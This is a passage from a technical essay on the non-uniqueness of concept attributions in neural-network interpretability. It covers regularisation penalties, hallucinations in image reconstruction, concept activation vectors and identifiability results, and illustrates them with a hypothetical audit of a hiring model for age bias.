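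Truncation and ridge produce very similar solutions, according to *The regularization theory of the Krylov iterative solvers LSQR and CGLS* (2017). That is true here of the vectors as a whole, since (0.52, 0.53) and (0.05, 0.95) are much closer to each other than either is to (−9, 10). But an auditor who reads only the entry for age would see 0.52 in one and 0.05 in the other, which differ by a factor of more than ten.

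### Bias and magnified noise

For each singular direction, *Nonlocal Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) gives the ridge estimate as

estimate = σ²/(σ² + λ) × truth + σ/(σ² + λ) × noise.

The error therefore has two parts. Ridge loses a fraction λ/(σ² + λ) of the truth, which is the bias, and it multiplies the noise by σ/(σ² + λ). In the weak direction of the hiring example, the unpenalised solution multiplies noise by 14. A penalty of 0.01 reduces this factor to 4.7 but loses 67 per cent of the truth, and a penalty of 0.1 reduces it to 0.67 but loses 95 per cent. Dolean and Tabeart (2026), in *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications*, warn that no algorithm can suppress the amplification of errors in an ill-conditioned problem. Ridge avoids this amplification only by losing most of the truth in that direction.

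The auditor can't calculate the bias and subtract it, because the bias depends on the unknown attributions. Penalising can also reverse the sign of an attribution. Increasing the ridge penalty shortens the vector as a whole, from 13.5 to 4.5, 0.95 and 0.50 in the table, but the entry for age changes sign.

What the auditor may say about age depends on how accurate the concept map is. If the map is exact, the joint attribution is −9, there was nothing to stabilise, and reporting +0.05 would be an error. If the coefficient of x₁ in the formula for experience might be −0.1 instead of 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 does not help much either, because the wrong coefficient would change the attributions to age and experience from +0.05 and +0.95 to +0.95 and −0.05. A penalty of 1 keeps both attributions positive in either case (+0.30 and +0.40, or +0.37 and +0.26), but the coefficient still determines which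 concept has the larger one.

That positive sign for age is stable because the penalty has removed almost everything that distinguishes age from experience, so it is no evidence against the model penalising age. An auditor who reports the positive sign should also report that it reverses below λ = 0.09.

### Penalties as prior beliefs

Statisticians can read a penalty as a belief the auditor held before examining the model. According to *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026), the ridge solution is the most probable one if the noise has variance 1 and each unknown has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. For other noise levels, λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If the auditor thinks the noise in the gradient's entries has a standard deviation of about 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.32, or a belief that the age attribution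 almost certainly lies between −1 and +1. In a dispute about age discrimination, this prior is close to assuming the employer's position that age has little effect.

The belief also depends on the units, as the pseudo-inverse does. Halving the unit of experience changes the age attribution at λ = 0.1 from +0.05 to −0.47. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes weighted penalties that keep the predictions the same under such a change of units. Standardising the concepts first has the same effect, but the result then depends on whose applications the auditor used to calculate the spread.

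A sparsity penalty replaces |a|² with the sum of the absolute values of the attributions. Shrinking an attribution that is already tiny barely reduces a squared penalty, but it reduces a sparsity penalty as much as shrinking a large one by the same amount, so many attributions end at exactly zero. In the hiring example, a sparsity penalty of 0.01 gives about −8 and +9. Any penalty from about 0.09 to 2.2 gives exactly zero for age, and at 0.1 experience gets +1.04. Someone could easily misreport that zero as "the model does not use age".

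*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that a penalty C(a) corresponds to a prior probability proportional to exp(−λC(a)). For the sparsity penalty, this prior has a sharp peak at zero, which expresses a belief that few of the listed concepts matter. That belief may be reasonable for a list of a hundred concepts, but it is harder to defend for a list of two when one of them is the subject of a lawsuit.

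A preference of this kind can work well when it matches the model. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance of a layer's activations among concepts and the outcome. When correlated concepts could explain the same variance, its rule assigns that variance to the strongest contributor. In a test on simulated images, only 15 of 100 candidate concepts influenced the model's activations. The method's error in the last layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better (0.14 against 0.15), because regression is well conditioned there.

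They also audited a skin-cancer classifier for a microscope artefact that had never appeared in its training images. Even when the artefact's correlation with melanoma in the audit data reached 0.94, their method assigned it less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers. A linear classifier trained to detect the artefact assigned it as much as 12 per cent. These results are good for lists where most concepts are irrelevant, but if a hiring model used both age and experience, the same rule would still assign their shared variance to one of them.

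A prior can even supply the concept's name. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) presents a method for naming variables that uses a regularizer to select one of several solutions that satisfy the constraints. Part of the regularizer pulls each unnamed variable towards the nearest entries in a bank of English phrases, so a variable with no good equivalent in the bank is still pulled towards a readable phrase.

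### Choosing the penalty

The discrepancy principle sets λ so that the misfit, |Jᵀa − ∇g|, equals the estimated noise. In the hiring example, the age attribution changes sign at a misfit of 0.9, so an auditor who estimates the noise at 0.8 would report a penalty for age, and one who estimates it at 0.95 would report a reward.

The rule also suits this problem poorly because it is designed for noisy data and a known matrix, whereas the auditor can compute the gradient almost exactly and has to estimate J. Applied literally, it gives almost no penalty. If the auditor treats the error in J as noise instead, the size of that noise depends on the attributions the auditor is trying to find. For example, an error of ε in the coefficient of x₁ has the same effect as an error in the gradient of ε times the attribution of experience.

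The L-curve method requires no estimate of the noise. The auditor plots the size of the solution against the misfit for many penalties, on logarithmic scales, and chooses the penalty at the corner of the L. The steep arm of the L comes from magnified noise, so with an exact gradient the hiring example has no steep arm and no clear corner. *The regularization theory of the Krylov iterative solvers LSQR and CGLS* concludes that none of the standard rules is reliable for every ill-posed problem.

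Cross-validation chooses the penalty that gives the best predictions. It needs many cases, so the auditor would regress the scores of many applicants on their age and experience. In the version that *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes, the auditor would divide the data into K parts, fit the regression on all but one, and measure the error on the part left out. The auditor would repeat this for each part and keep the penalty with the lowest average error.

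However, good predictions don't determine the attribution. Suppose x₀ and x₁ are unrelated among applicants and x₁ varies a tenth as much as x₀. Then attributions of −9 for age and +10 for experience predict the scores perfectly, +0.05 and +0.95 account for 99.2 per cent of the variance, and +1 and 0 account for 99.0 per cent. The attribution to age is negative in the first case and positive in the other two, yet accuracy differs by at most one percentage point.

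Small errors in the records would make the correct answer look worse than the others. If the recorded ages and experience each had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, attributions of −9 and +10 would magnify them into prediction errors with a variance of 1.81. The variance of the scores is only 1.01, so giving everyone the average score would predict better. Attributions of +0.05 and +0.95 would still account for 98.3 per cent of that variance. Cross-validation would therefore favour a substantial penalty, which would be right if the goal were to predict scores from imperfect records. But the auditor wants to know how the model treats age, and the best predictor gives age the wrong sign.

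### Reporting an average instead of a full solution

George Backus and Freeman Gilbert proposed a different approach in 1968, which *Approaches to the Inverse Fourier Transformation with Limited and Discrete Data* (2025) traces to the estimation of mass density in geology. They asked which averages of the unknowns the data can determine. Any weighted sum of the data measures a weighted combination of the unknowns, whose weights form the averaging kernel. They chose the sum so that the kernel adds up to 1 and is concentrated on the unknown of interest. According to *Source Reconstruction as an Inverse Problem*, the method lets one explicitly balance a narrower kernel against a more stable estimate.

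For attributions, the data are the entries of ∇g. If the auditor weights them by a vector q, the sum is q·∇g and the kernel is Jq. The hiring example offers these choices, among others:

| Weights on x₀ and x₁ | Kernel on age and experience | Value | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, −2 | 0.6, 0.4 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1, −10 | 1, 0 | −9 | 10 |

Isolating age multiplies the noise by twenty times as much as averaging age and experience equally.

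The vector q is a change in the activation, Jq is the resulting change in the concepts, and q·∇g is the change in the score. The top row shows that the score rises when age and experience rise together by the same amount. This finding held even when the formula for experience was in doubt, and the auditor can report it without choosing a penalty.

The same calculation shows what ridge measures. *Spatial distribution of interstellar dust in the Sun vicinity* (2010) shows that, for a general prior and apart from noise, the estimate minus the prior equals a resolution operator applied to the truth minus the prior. At λ = 0.1, the ridge estimate for age is therefore 0.50 times the true age attribution plus 0.45 times the true experience attribution. These two terms are roughly −4.5 and +4.5, so they nearly cancel. An auditor who publishes a penalised attribution should publish these weights with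 it.

A well-determined average may still be too broad to be useful. In particle physics, *Tackling inverse problems for PDFs from lattice QCD* (2026) notes that the kernel is often too wide for the method to resolve sharp peaks. A court that asks about age alone will not get an answer from an equal average of age and experience, but it will at least know what the auditor measured.

### Invented details in medical images

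Medical imaging has the same problem on a larger scale. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) consider a magnetic resonance (MRI) image of 256 × 256 pixels made from a quarter of the usual measurements. The null space of these measurements has 49,152 dimensions. The reconstruction method fills in those dimensions according to its prior and can add structures the patient does not have.

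Bhadra and colleagues call such structures hallucinations. They divide an image into a part that a truncated pseudo-inverse can recover stably and a null part that it cannot, and define a null-space hallucination as an error in what a reconstruction method fills in for the null part. They simulated MRI scans with a third of the measurements and trained a neural network on 2,500 images of adult brains. The learned prior gave the network a clear advantage only when new images resembled the training set. In the regions flagged for hallucinations, the median similarity between the network's output and the true image was 0.84 for new adult brains, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.71 for a classical method that penalises abrupt changes. On scans of children with epilepsy, from other machines, the network scored 0.75 and the classical method 0.73.

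Gottschling and colleagues prove that a stable method can hallucinate. Suppose a detail changes the measurements by at most δ, and a method reconstructs an image containing that detail to within δ. Suppose also that changing the measurements changes the output by at most L times as much. If we remove the detail and allow noise of up to δ, the measurements change by at most 2δ, so the output changes by at most 2Lδ. The method therefore still returns the image with the detail, to within (1 + 2L)δ.

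They demonstrated this with a brain image to which they had added a Mickey Mouse figure, hidden in the null space, and a thumb that the measurements could detect. A network trained to reconstruct that image later added Mickey Mouse to a brain image that did not contain him, but it did not add the thumb. A method can test well and still make such errors, because the test images may all belong to the set on which it performs well. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of accelerated MRI in which image quality was unchanged or better in 95.7 per cent of sequences, yet 84.8 per cent had new artefacts.

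The argument about details also applies to attributions, because it holds for any stable method and any matrix. Raising the age attribution by 1 and lowering the experience attribution by 1 changes the gradient by only 0.1. A method stable enough to ignore a difference of 0.1 will give nearly the same attributions for two models that differ in this way, so it cannot be right about both. Sparsity offers limited protection. Gottschling and colleagues explain that their theorem typically doesn't apply to sparse reconstruction if the matrix satisfies a condition which, roughly, ensures that no change to only a few entries lies in the null space. Two identical concepts violate this condition, because raising one attribution and lowering the other by the same amount changes only two entries and leaves the gradient the same.

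Other parts of the imaging work do not transfer to attribution. Iagaru and colleagues can bound the size of hallucinations without knowing the true image, but they need a known forward model and a set of realistic images. The auditor has only an estimate of J, and there is no collection of true attributions to show what a realistic one looks like.

Bhadra and colleagues count the truncated pseudo-inverse as free of hallucinations because it leaves the null part at zero, although they acknowledge that it can still produce artefacts. A radiologist may well recognise the resulting image as incomplete, but in the hiring example truncation gives +0.52 for age, which looks like any other finding.

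In the two-entry example, the attribution of age is a fact, just as a patient's anatomy is a fact even where the scanner cannot detect it. But once the score also depends on how recent the applicant's software skills are, inspecting the model more closely cannot supply the missing part of the attribution, because the auditor must first decide whether a comparison that varies age should also vary how recent those skills are.

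## Estimating concept directions from labelled examples

The calculations so far used a formula for each concept. An auditor who has only résumés marked "over 40" or "under 40" must first estimate the direction for age, usually as a concept activation vector (CAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced CAVs along with TCAV, a test of whether a model's output responds to the concept. The auditor can choose the concept after the model is trained.

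Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, set out the procedure:

1. Collect inputs that show the concept, and other inputs for comparison, often drawn at random from the training data.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activation at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weight vector v, which is at right angles to the boundary, is the CAV.
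4. For each input of interest, compute the sensitivity ∇g·v, which is positive if a small step along v raises the output.
5. Report the share of inputs with positive sensitivity, called the TCAV score. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes the output up, a score near 0 means that it pushes the output down, and 0.5 means no consistent effect.

### Many boundaries fit the same examples

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) writes the third step as inequalities that require v·a to be at least zero for every activation a with the concept and negative for every activation without it. Such inequalities rarely have only one solution. Suppose the auditor has one older applicant with activation (1, 0.5) and one younger applicant with activation (−1, −0.5). The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) all classify both correctly. If the score is z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the activation's two entries,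 the sensitivities along these directions are +1, −1 and +2.

The classifier's penalty determines which direction it chooses. A support vector machine with the usual squared penalty chooses the direction with the widest gap between the groups, here (1, 0.5), and a sparsity penalty chooses (1, 0). With no penalty, logistic regression has no solution, because doubling the length of any direction that separates the examples improves the fit. The problem then violates the first of Hadamard's conditions, that a solution exists.

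The examples constrain v much less in a real layer. With 100 résumés and 1,000 activation entries, the directions orthogonal to every example form a space of at least 900 dimensions, and the auditor can add any of them to v without changing the classifier's outputs on these résumés. A squared penalty, like the pseudo-inverse, sets the part of v in that space to zero, because that part adds length without improving the fit.

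### The best readout is not the direction of change

More examples would narrow that choice, but they would not fix a problem that *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described for brain recordings. The paper's numbers illustrate the problem equally well for résumés. Suppose z₁ averages 1.5 among older applicants and −1.5 among younger ones, while z₂ averages zero in both groups. Within each group, z₁ has variance 1.02, z₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30.

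The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it weights z₂ twice as heavily as z₁, even though z₂ alone carries no information about age. The z₂ term cancels noise. When noise pushes z₁ up, z₂ tends to be low, so adding 2z₂ reduces the variance within each group from 1.02 to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42. The gap between the groups stays at 3, so the correlation with the age label rises from 0.83 for z₁ alone to 0.92 for z₁ + 2z₂.

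These weights predict an applicant's age very well, but they are misleading as the direction v in ∇g·v. On average, older and younger applicants differ along (1, 0). If the score is z₁ − z₂, it rises by 1 along that direction, but the derivative along the CAV (1, 2) is 1 − 2 = −1, so the auditor would report a penalty for age even though older applicants score higher on average. If the score is z₂ alone, the derivative along the CAV is +2, although the two groups have the same average score.

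Haufe and colleagues call the classifier a backward model because it computes the concept from the data. A forward model describes how the data change with the concept, and they call the direction of that change a pattern. To convert a linear classifier's weights into a pattern, one multiplies them by the covariance matrix of all the activations, then divides by the variance of the classifier's output. Here this gives (2.67, 0)/2.67 = (1, 0). *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies the same conversion to recordings from a patient's brain.

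The pattern is also the smallest change, measured by whitened distance, that raises the classifier's output by one unit. Choosing between the weights and the pattern therefore amounts to choosing a distance, which Concept Gradient also requires.

The penalty makes the distinction between the two less clear. Suppose the auditor fits the labels +1 and −1 by ridge regression, adding λ|v|² to the mean squared error. The fitted direction is then proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30). The table shows it scaled so that its first entry is 1.

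| Penalty λ | Direction | Sensitivity of z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −1 |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | +0.74 |
| very large | (1, 0) | +1 |

As λ grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the pattern. The software's default λ could therefore determine whether the audit reports a penalty for age, no effect or a reward.

### Pattern vectors in image networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using the pattern as the CAV. With two labels, the pattern is the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average of those without. If an engineer multiplies one activation entry by ten, the pattern's entry also grows tenfold, as a change in the activation should, whereas the classifier's unpenalised weight on it shrinks tenfold. The score's gradient with respect to that entry also shrinks tenfold, so a vendor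 could not change the sensitivity along the pattern by rescaling, provided the auditor doesn't divide the sensitivity by the pattern's length.

Pahde and colleagues tested the idea on images to which they could add a concept. They put timestamps on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, and brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single body part. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true concept direction than the classifier weights were, while the weights separated the examples better. The pattern's closer alignment is not very surprising, because they defined the true direction as the change in the activation when the concept is added to an image, and the pattern estimates an average of such changes.

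The birds are a fairer test. The network had to use the defining part because all other parts were random, so a correct TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The pattern gave the most extreme score possible on all three networks, but classifier weights did so only on ResNet18. On VGG16, noise in the weights gave wings a negative sensitivity for birds that were recognisable only by their wings.

Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore the timestamp by penalising sensitivity along the estimated direction. Using the pattern as that direction reduced the share of VGG16's attribution on the timestamp from 62 to 26 per cent, while using classifier weights never reduced it below 54 per cent. On the other two networks, no method changed the share much. They still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present in an input.

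### Correlated concepts

The proof that patterns resist noise assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label, but experience is not independent of age. Suppose z₁ stores age and z₂ stores experience, and the "over 40" résumés average 2 units more in age and 1.6 units more in experience than the others, so the pattern is (2, 1.6). A score of −z₁ + 1.5z₂ penalises age at fixed experience, yet its sensitivity along the pattern is −2 + 2.4 = +0.4.

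Classifier weights do better here because z₁ alone determines the label, so a well-fitted classifier with enough examples will put nearly all its weight on z₁. But if the model stores age along (1, 0) and experience along (1, 1), reading out age requires the weights (1, −1). Changing age at fixed experience still moves the activation along (1, 0). The auditor can't tell from the labels alone which situation applies.

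Better-contrasted examples help with both. If the auditor compares older and younger applicants with the same experience, the difference in average activations is (2, 0) and the sensitivity is −2, which has the right sign. The auditor can also regress the activations on age and experience together. Either way, the estimate depends on the few applicants whose experience is unusual for their age. At a correlation of 0.95, estimating the age direction to a given precision takes about ten times as many résumés as it would if age and experience were uncorrelated. Matching on experience also doesn't remove differences in education or career gaps.

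Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger set of examples can still represent the concept badly. They cite Nicolson and colleagues, who found that CAVs become entangled with related concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that CAVs for the same concept could point in quite different directions when the examples came from different datasets.

Another reply is to drop the assumption that a flat boundary can separate the examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions, which have curved boundaries. These suit a concept whose examples form several separate clusters, but a curved boundary between older and younger applicants mixes age with experience as easily as a flat one. There are also more ways to fit a curved boundary to the same labels, so the answer is no closer to being unique.

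### How much the estimates vary

In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measured how closely repeated fits agree. They used three object detectors and three image classifiers, with concepts such as heads, legs and stripes. For each concept they fitted 15 CAVs from different starting conditions, training on 80 examples and testing on 20.

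In one layer of the detector YOLOv5, the CAVs recognised their concepts well, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.94. But the average cosine similarity between two fits of the same concept was only 0.66 (an angle of about 48 degrees), and in the shallowest layer examined it was 0.35 (about 70 degrees). A fully optimised classifier with a squared penalty should reach the same solution from any starting point, so some of this variation probably comes from stopping the training early.

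Averaging each activation over the positions in the image, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate, raised the similarity of the fitted directions in YOLOv5 to between 0.86 and 0.98. Averaging over the channels instead, which keeps only the positions, gave almost identical directions in the last layer of ResNet50 (similarity 0.98), but they were poor at detecting the concept (F1 score 0.42).

Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 examples per concept, because using 80 was usually only slightly better. They also checked the gradient, the other half of the sensitivity, by averaging it over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image. This reversed the sign of about 10 per cent of the attributions in the shallowest ResNet50 layer and none in the deepest.

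Wenkmann and Garreau studied how CAVs vary when the comparison examples are drawn at random. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that when the concept examples are fixed and the number of comparison examples, N, grows, the CAV approaches a fixed vector and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They checked this on images, text, tables and image–text models by fitting 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300. For a ResNet50 layer, the total variance of the CAV's entries followed 7.71/N + 0.10, falling from about 0.87 at N = 10 to 0.13 at N = 300. The constant 0.10 is not part of the theory, and it made up most of the variance at N = 300.

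The TCAV score often fails to converge even when the CAV does, because it measures the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity. If an input's sensitivity along the limiting vector is exactly zero, its estimated sensitivity is just noise, which is about equally likely to be positive or negative however small it becomes. If the model is nearly linear above the chosen layer, the gradient is almost the same for every input, so all the signs can flip together and the score can jump between 0 and 1.

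In one test, which resembles an audit, they trained a small network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and used "female" and "male" as concepts. With the support vector machine that the original TCAV software uses by default, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off at between 0.05 and 0.10. That is a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two runs could easily give opposite results on whether being female raises or lowers the prediction.

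Repeating the fit with fresh random examples and averaging the scores over s independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs of modest size over one large run. For a stable direction, they recommend using the difference of means with as many examples as possible. TCAV also includes a t-test of whether the scores across runs differ from chance.

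The test guards against one unlucky draw, but it can't detect an error in the concept examples, layer or penalty because every run shares them. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, nearly every large unpenalised run would wrongly indicate that the model penalises age, and the t-test result would be highly significant.

### Information the model has but does not use

A classifier can find age in the activations even if the score does not depend on it. For example, a model may carry graduation dates through many layers without using them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that classifiers can extract properties that a network encodes but does not use for its task. TCAV goes further than such a classifier by multiplying the direction by the score's gradient. But if the direction is contaminated, the product can be large for a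 concept that does not affect the score, as it was when the score was z₂ alone.

Classifiers can succeed even on untrained networks, as the paper's experiment on a BERT model with random weights showed. The paper therefore proposes a control in which the auditor applies the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and counts how many, k, do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1).

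The paper compared BERT with 20 random copies of it. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, classifiers trained on every layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. A third test used a small language model called Pythia to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Its random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already contain some geographic information, and only Pythia's final layers did clearly better than the copies.

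With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one copy matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095, so the test can easily miss a real difference. This may partly explain the sentiment result, since the later layers did outperform the random copies by a wider margin. Passing the control shows that training added the information or made it easier to read, but not that the model uses it.

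The paper presents this control as a minimal standard and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify the distribution of questions that the explanation should answer, the class of explanations they will consider, and a measure of error. The best explanation has the lowest expected error, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that error. Researchers would then report a confidence set, or a probability distribution over explanations, instead of a single explanation.

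Stating the question first would settle some of the disagreements above. If the auditor asks how average scores differ between older and younger applicants, the answer for z₁ − z₂ is positive, and the −1 from the classifier weights measures something else. If the auditor asks about age at fixed experience, unmatched résumés may not be enough to answer the question.

An uncertainty estimate reflects only the choices the auditor allows to vary. Resampling the random examples gives an interval that shrinks as N grows, even if the penalty or the choice of concept examples determines the sign. The paper suggests that a Bayesian analysis would expose non-identifiability by leaving the probability spread over all the explanations that fit equally well. This requires a prior already spread over them, because the data never update the prior along the null space.

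## When concepts found without labels are unique

An auditor without labels has to learn both a dictionary and its codes from the activations. The usual assumption is that each activation is z = Dc, where the columns of the dictionary D are the concept directions and the code c lists the concepts' values for one input, such as an applicant's age and experience. Replacing D with DR and c with R⁻¹c leaves every activation unchanged for any invertible matrix R.

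Some of these replacements are harmless because they only reorder the concepts, or double a concept's values and halve its direction vector. The rest mix concepts together, and the auditor needs a further assumption to rule them out.

### Rotating two Gaussian concepts

Suppose that age c₁ and education c₂ are independent among applicants, that both have a standard Gaussian distribution, and that the model stores them as z = (c₁, c₂). Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(c₁² + c₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by any angle therefore produces two new quantities that are also independent and Gaussian. At 45 degrees they are

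u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and v = (c₂ − c₁)/√2.

Even with unlimited activations, the auditor can't determine whether the concepts are age and education or u and v, because both descriptions give the same cloud of points. But their attributions differ. If the score is c₂ − c₁, age gets −1 and education gets +1. In the rotated description the score is √2v, so the whole attribution goes to v. The applicants with the highest v are young and highly educated, so someone might well name v "recent graduate", and the audit would then not show the penalty for age.

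If both concepts had uniform distributions instead, the points would fill a square, and u and v would no longer be independent. For example, v must be zero at the corner where u is largest. We could then recover the original axes from the shape of the cloud.

### Four ways to rule out mixtures

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) proves four results about when a method recovers the true concepts up to order and scale. All four assume that z = Dc holds exactly and that there are as many concepts as dimensions.

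**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. It recovers the concepts if they are uncorrelated, have different variances, and lie along perpendicular directions of equal length. It fails if the directions are not perpendicular. For example, if two independent concepts with equal variances are stored along (1, 0) and (1, 1), PCA returns (1, 0.62) and (−0.62, 1), neither of which is a concept direction. PCA is also unstable when the variances are close. If they are 1.02 and 1.00, a chance correlation of 0.01, which is typical for 10,000 résumés, rotates the directions it returns by 22.5 degrees.

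**Independent component analysis (ICA)** looks for a linear transformation that makes the components statistically independent. The concepts must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian, but their directions need not be perpendicular. Age and experience violate the independence assumption. Suppose experience is 0.8 × age + 0.6 × r, where r is independent of age and measures how unusual someone's experience is for their age. If age and r are not Gaussian, ICA returns age and r, and its direction for age includes 0.8 times the direction for experience. As with the pattern vectors for correlated concepts, an auditor who uses this direction may report that the model rewards age when it penalises age at fixed experience.

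**Disjoint mechanism analysis** uses the concepts' effects on the input instead of their distribution. It assumes that each concept changes its own group of pixels, as a bird's wing colour and head colour do, and that image changes no concept could cause don't affect the network. Suppose c₁ brightens one pixel and c₂ another, and the activation's entries are c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂. Each entry responds to both pixels. Only the entries' sum and difference respond to one pixel each, so these must be the concepts, however strongly they are correlated. The method fails when two concepts change the same pixels, such as the colour and width of a bar.

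**Independent mechanism analysis** allows such overlaps as long as the concepts' effects, written as vectors of pixel changes, are perpendicular. This condition alone is too weak, because the gradients of the mixed entries in the two-pixel example, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are also perpendicular. The auditor also needs an image in which the relative strength of the effects is different. If the first pixel responds twice as strongly there, the mixed gradients become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are not perpendicular, while those of the true concepts still are. The method fails if the effects always keep the same proportions. In an example from Leemann and colleagues, it cannot distinguish the left and right halves of a sky from the upper and lower halves.

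### How the four methods performed

To test the methods on trained networks, Leemann and colleagues used computer-generated images of shapes that varied in six factors, such as floor colour and object size. They correlated two of the factors, trained four types of autoencoder designed to separate factors, and applied each method to the resulting activations. They also tested an image classifier and photographs of a robot arm. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each direction found predicts exactly one true factor.

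| Network and data | Network's own axes | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, floor and background colour correlated | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FactorVAE, orientation and size correlated | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Classifier, no correlation | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Classifier, two colours correlated | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
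| BetaTCVAE, robot photographs, two colours correlated | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 29 per cent is for disjoint mechanisms over the network's own axes, shown in the top row. Their gain over ICA is 12 per cent. On the generated shapes, disjoint mechanisms scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair, all except FactorVAE with orientation and size.

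ICA scored far higher than the other methods on the classifier without correlation, as the theory predicts. On the robot photographs, the network's own axes scored best in 5 of 12 cases. Leemann and colleagues attribute this to poor training, because the autoencoder they inspected reproduced the robot arm only as a blur. The explanation is plausible, but an auditor without the true factors could not compute these scores and might not notice the problem.

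One experiment compared 30 directions discovered in a bird classifier, for which there was no list of true concepts, with 312 annotated attributes. The average rank correlation with the best-matching attribute was 0.56 for disjoint mechanisms, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39 for ICA. Two existing methods without any guarantee reached 0.53 and 0.55, so the guarantee brought little practical advantage.

### More concepts than dimensions

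A language model's activation usually has a few thousand entries, but many researchers think it stores far more concepts than that along overlapping directions, which they call superposition. If they are right, D has more columns than rows, so it has a null space, and even an auditor who knew D exactly could not recover c from z = Dc without another assumption. The usual assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any one input.

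The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Suppose a model stores age along (1, 0), experience along (0, 1) and seniority along (1, 1)/√2. Any two of these directions are independent, but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. If an activation has a code with k non-zero entries, and k is less than half the spark, then no other code for that activation is as sparse. Two codes for the same activation differ by a vector in the dictionary's null space, where every non-zero vector has at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. If both codes had at most k non-zero entries, their difference would have at most 2k, which is less than the spark, so the codes must be the same.

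Here only codes with a single active concept are guaranteed to be unique. The activation (2, 1) could be 2 units of age and 1 of experience, or 1 unit of age and √2 of seniority. Both codes have two active concepts, and the activation gives no basis for choosing between them.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible in general, but its mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions, is easy to compute. A code with k active concepts is unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. A coherence of 0.1 guarantees uniqueness for up to 5 active concepts. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.9 reduces that number to 1 for the entire dictionary, even if all other pairs are perpendicular.

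Uniqueness doesn't make a code stable. The restricted isometry property covers both by requiring that

(1 − δ)|c|² ≤ |Dc|² ≤ (1 + δ)|c|²

for every code c with at most 2k non-zero entries. If δ is below 1, no two codes with k active concepts give the same activation, and an error in the activation grows by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − δ) in the code. Take unit directions along (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the gradients of age and experience in the earlier hiring example. Their cosine is 0.995, so for k = 1 δ is also 0.995 and the factor is about 14. An activation error of only 0.1 can turn one unit of age into one unit of experience.

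Random dictionaries allow recovery with many more active concepts than the coherence bound suggests. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites the result that recovery is very likely when the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times K log(N/K), where K of N concepts are active. For 100 active concepts out of a million, K log(N/K) is about 920, while a mid-sized language model may have 4,096 dimensions. But the result assumes that the dictionary is known, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

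### What sparse autoencoders provably recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary and the codes together. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The SAE then approximates the activation from these outputs.

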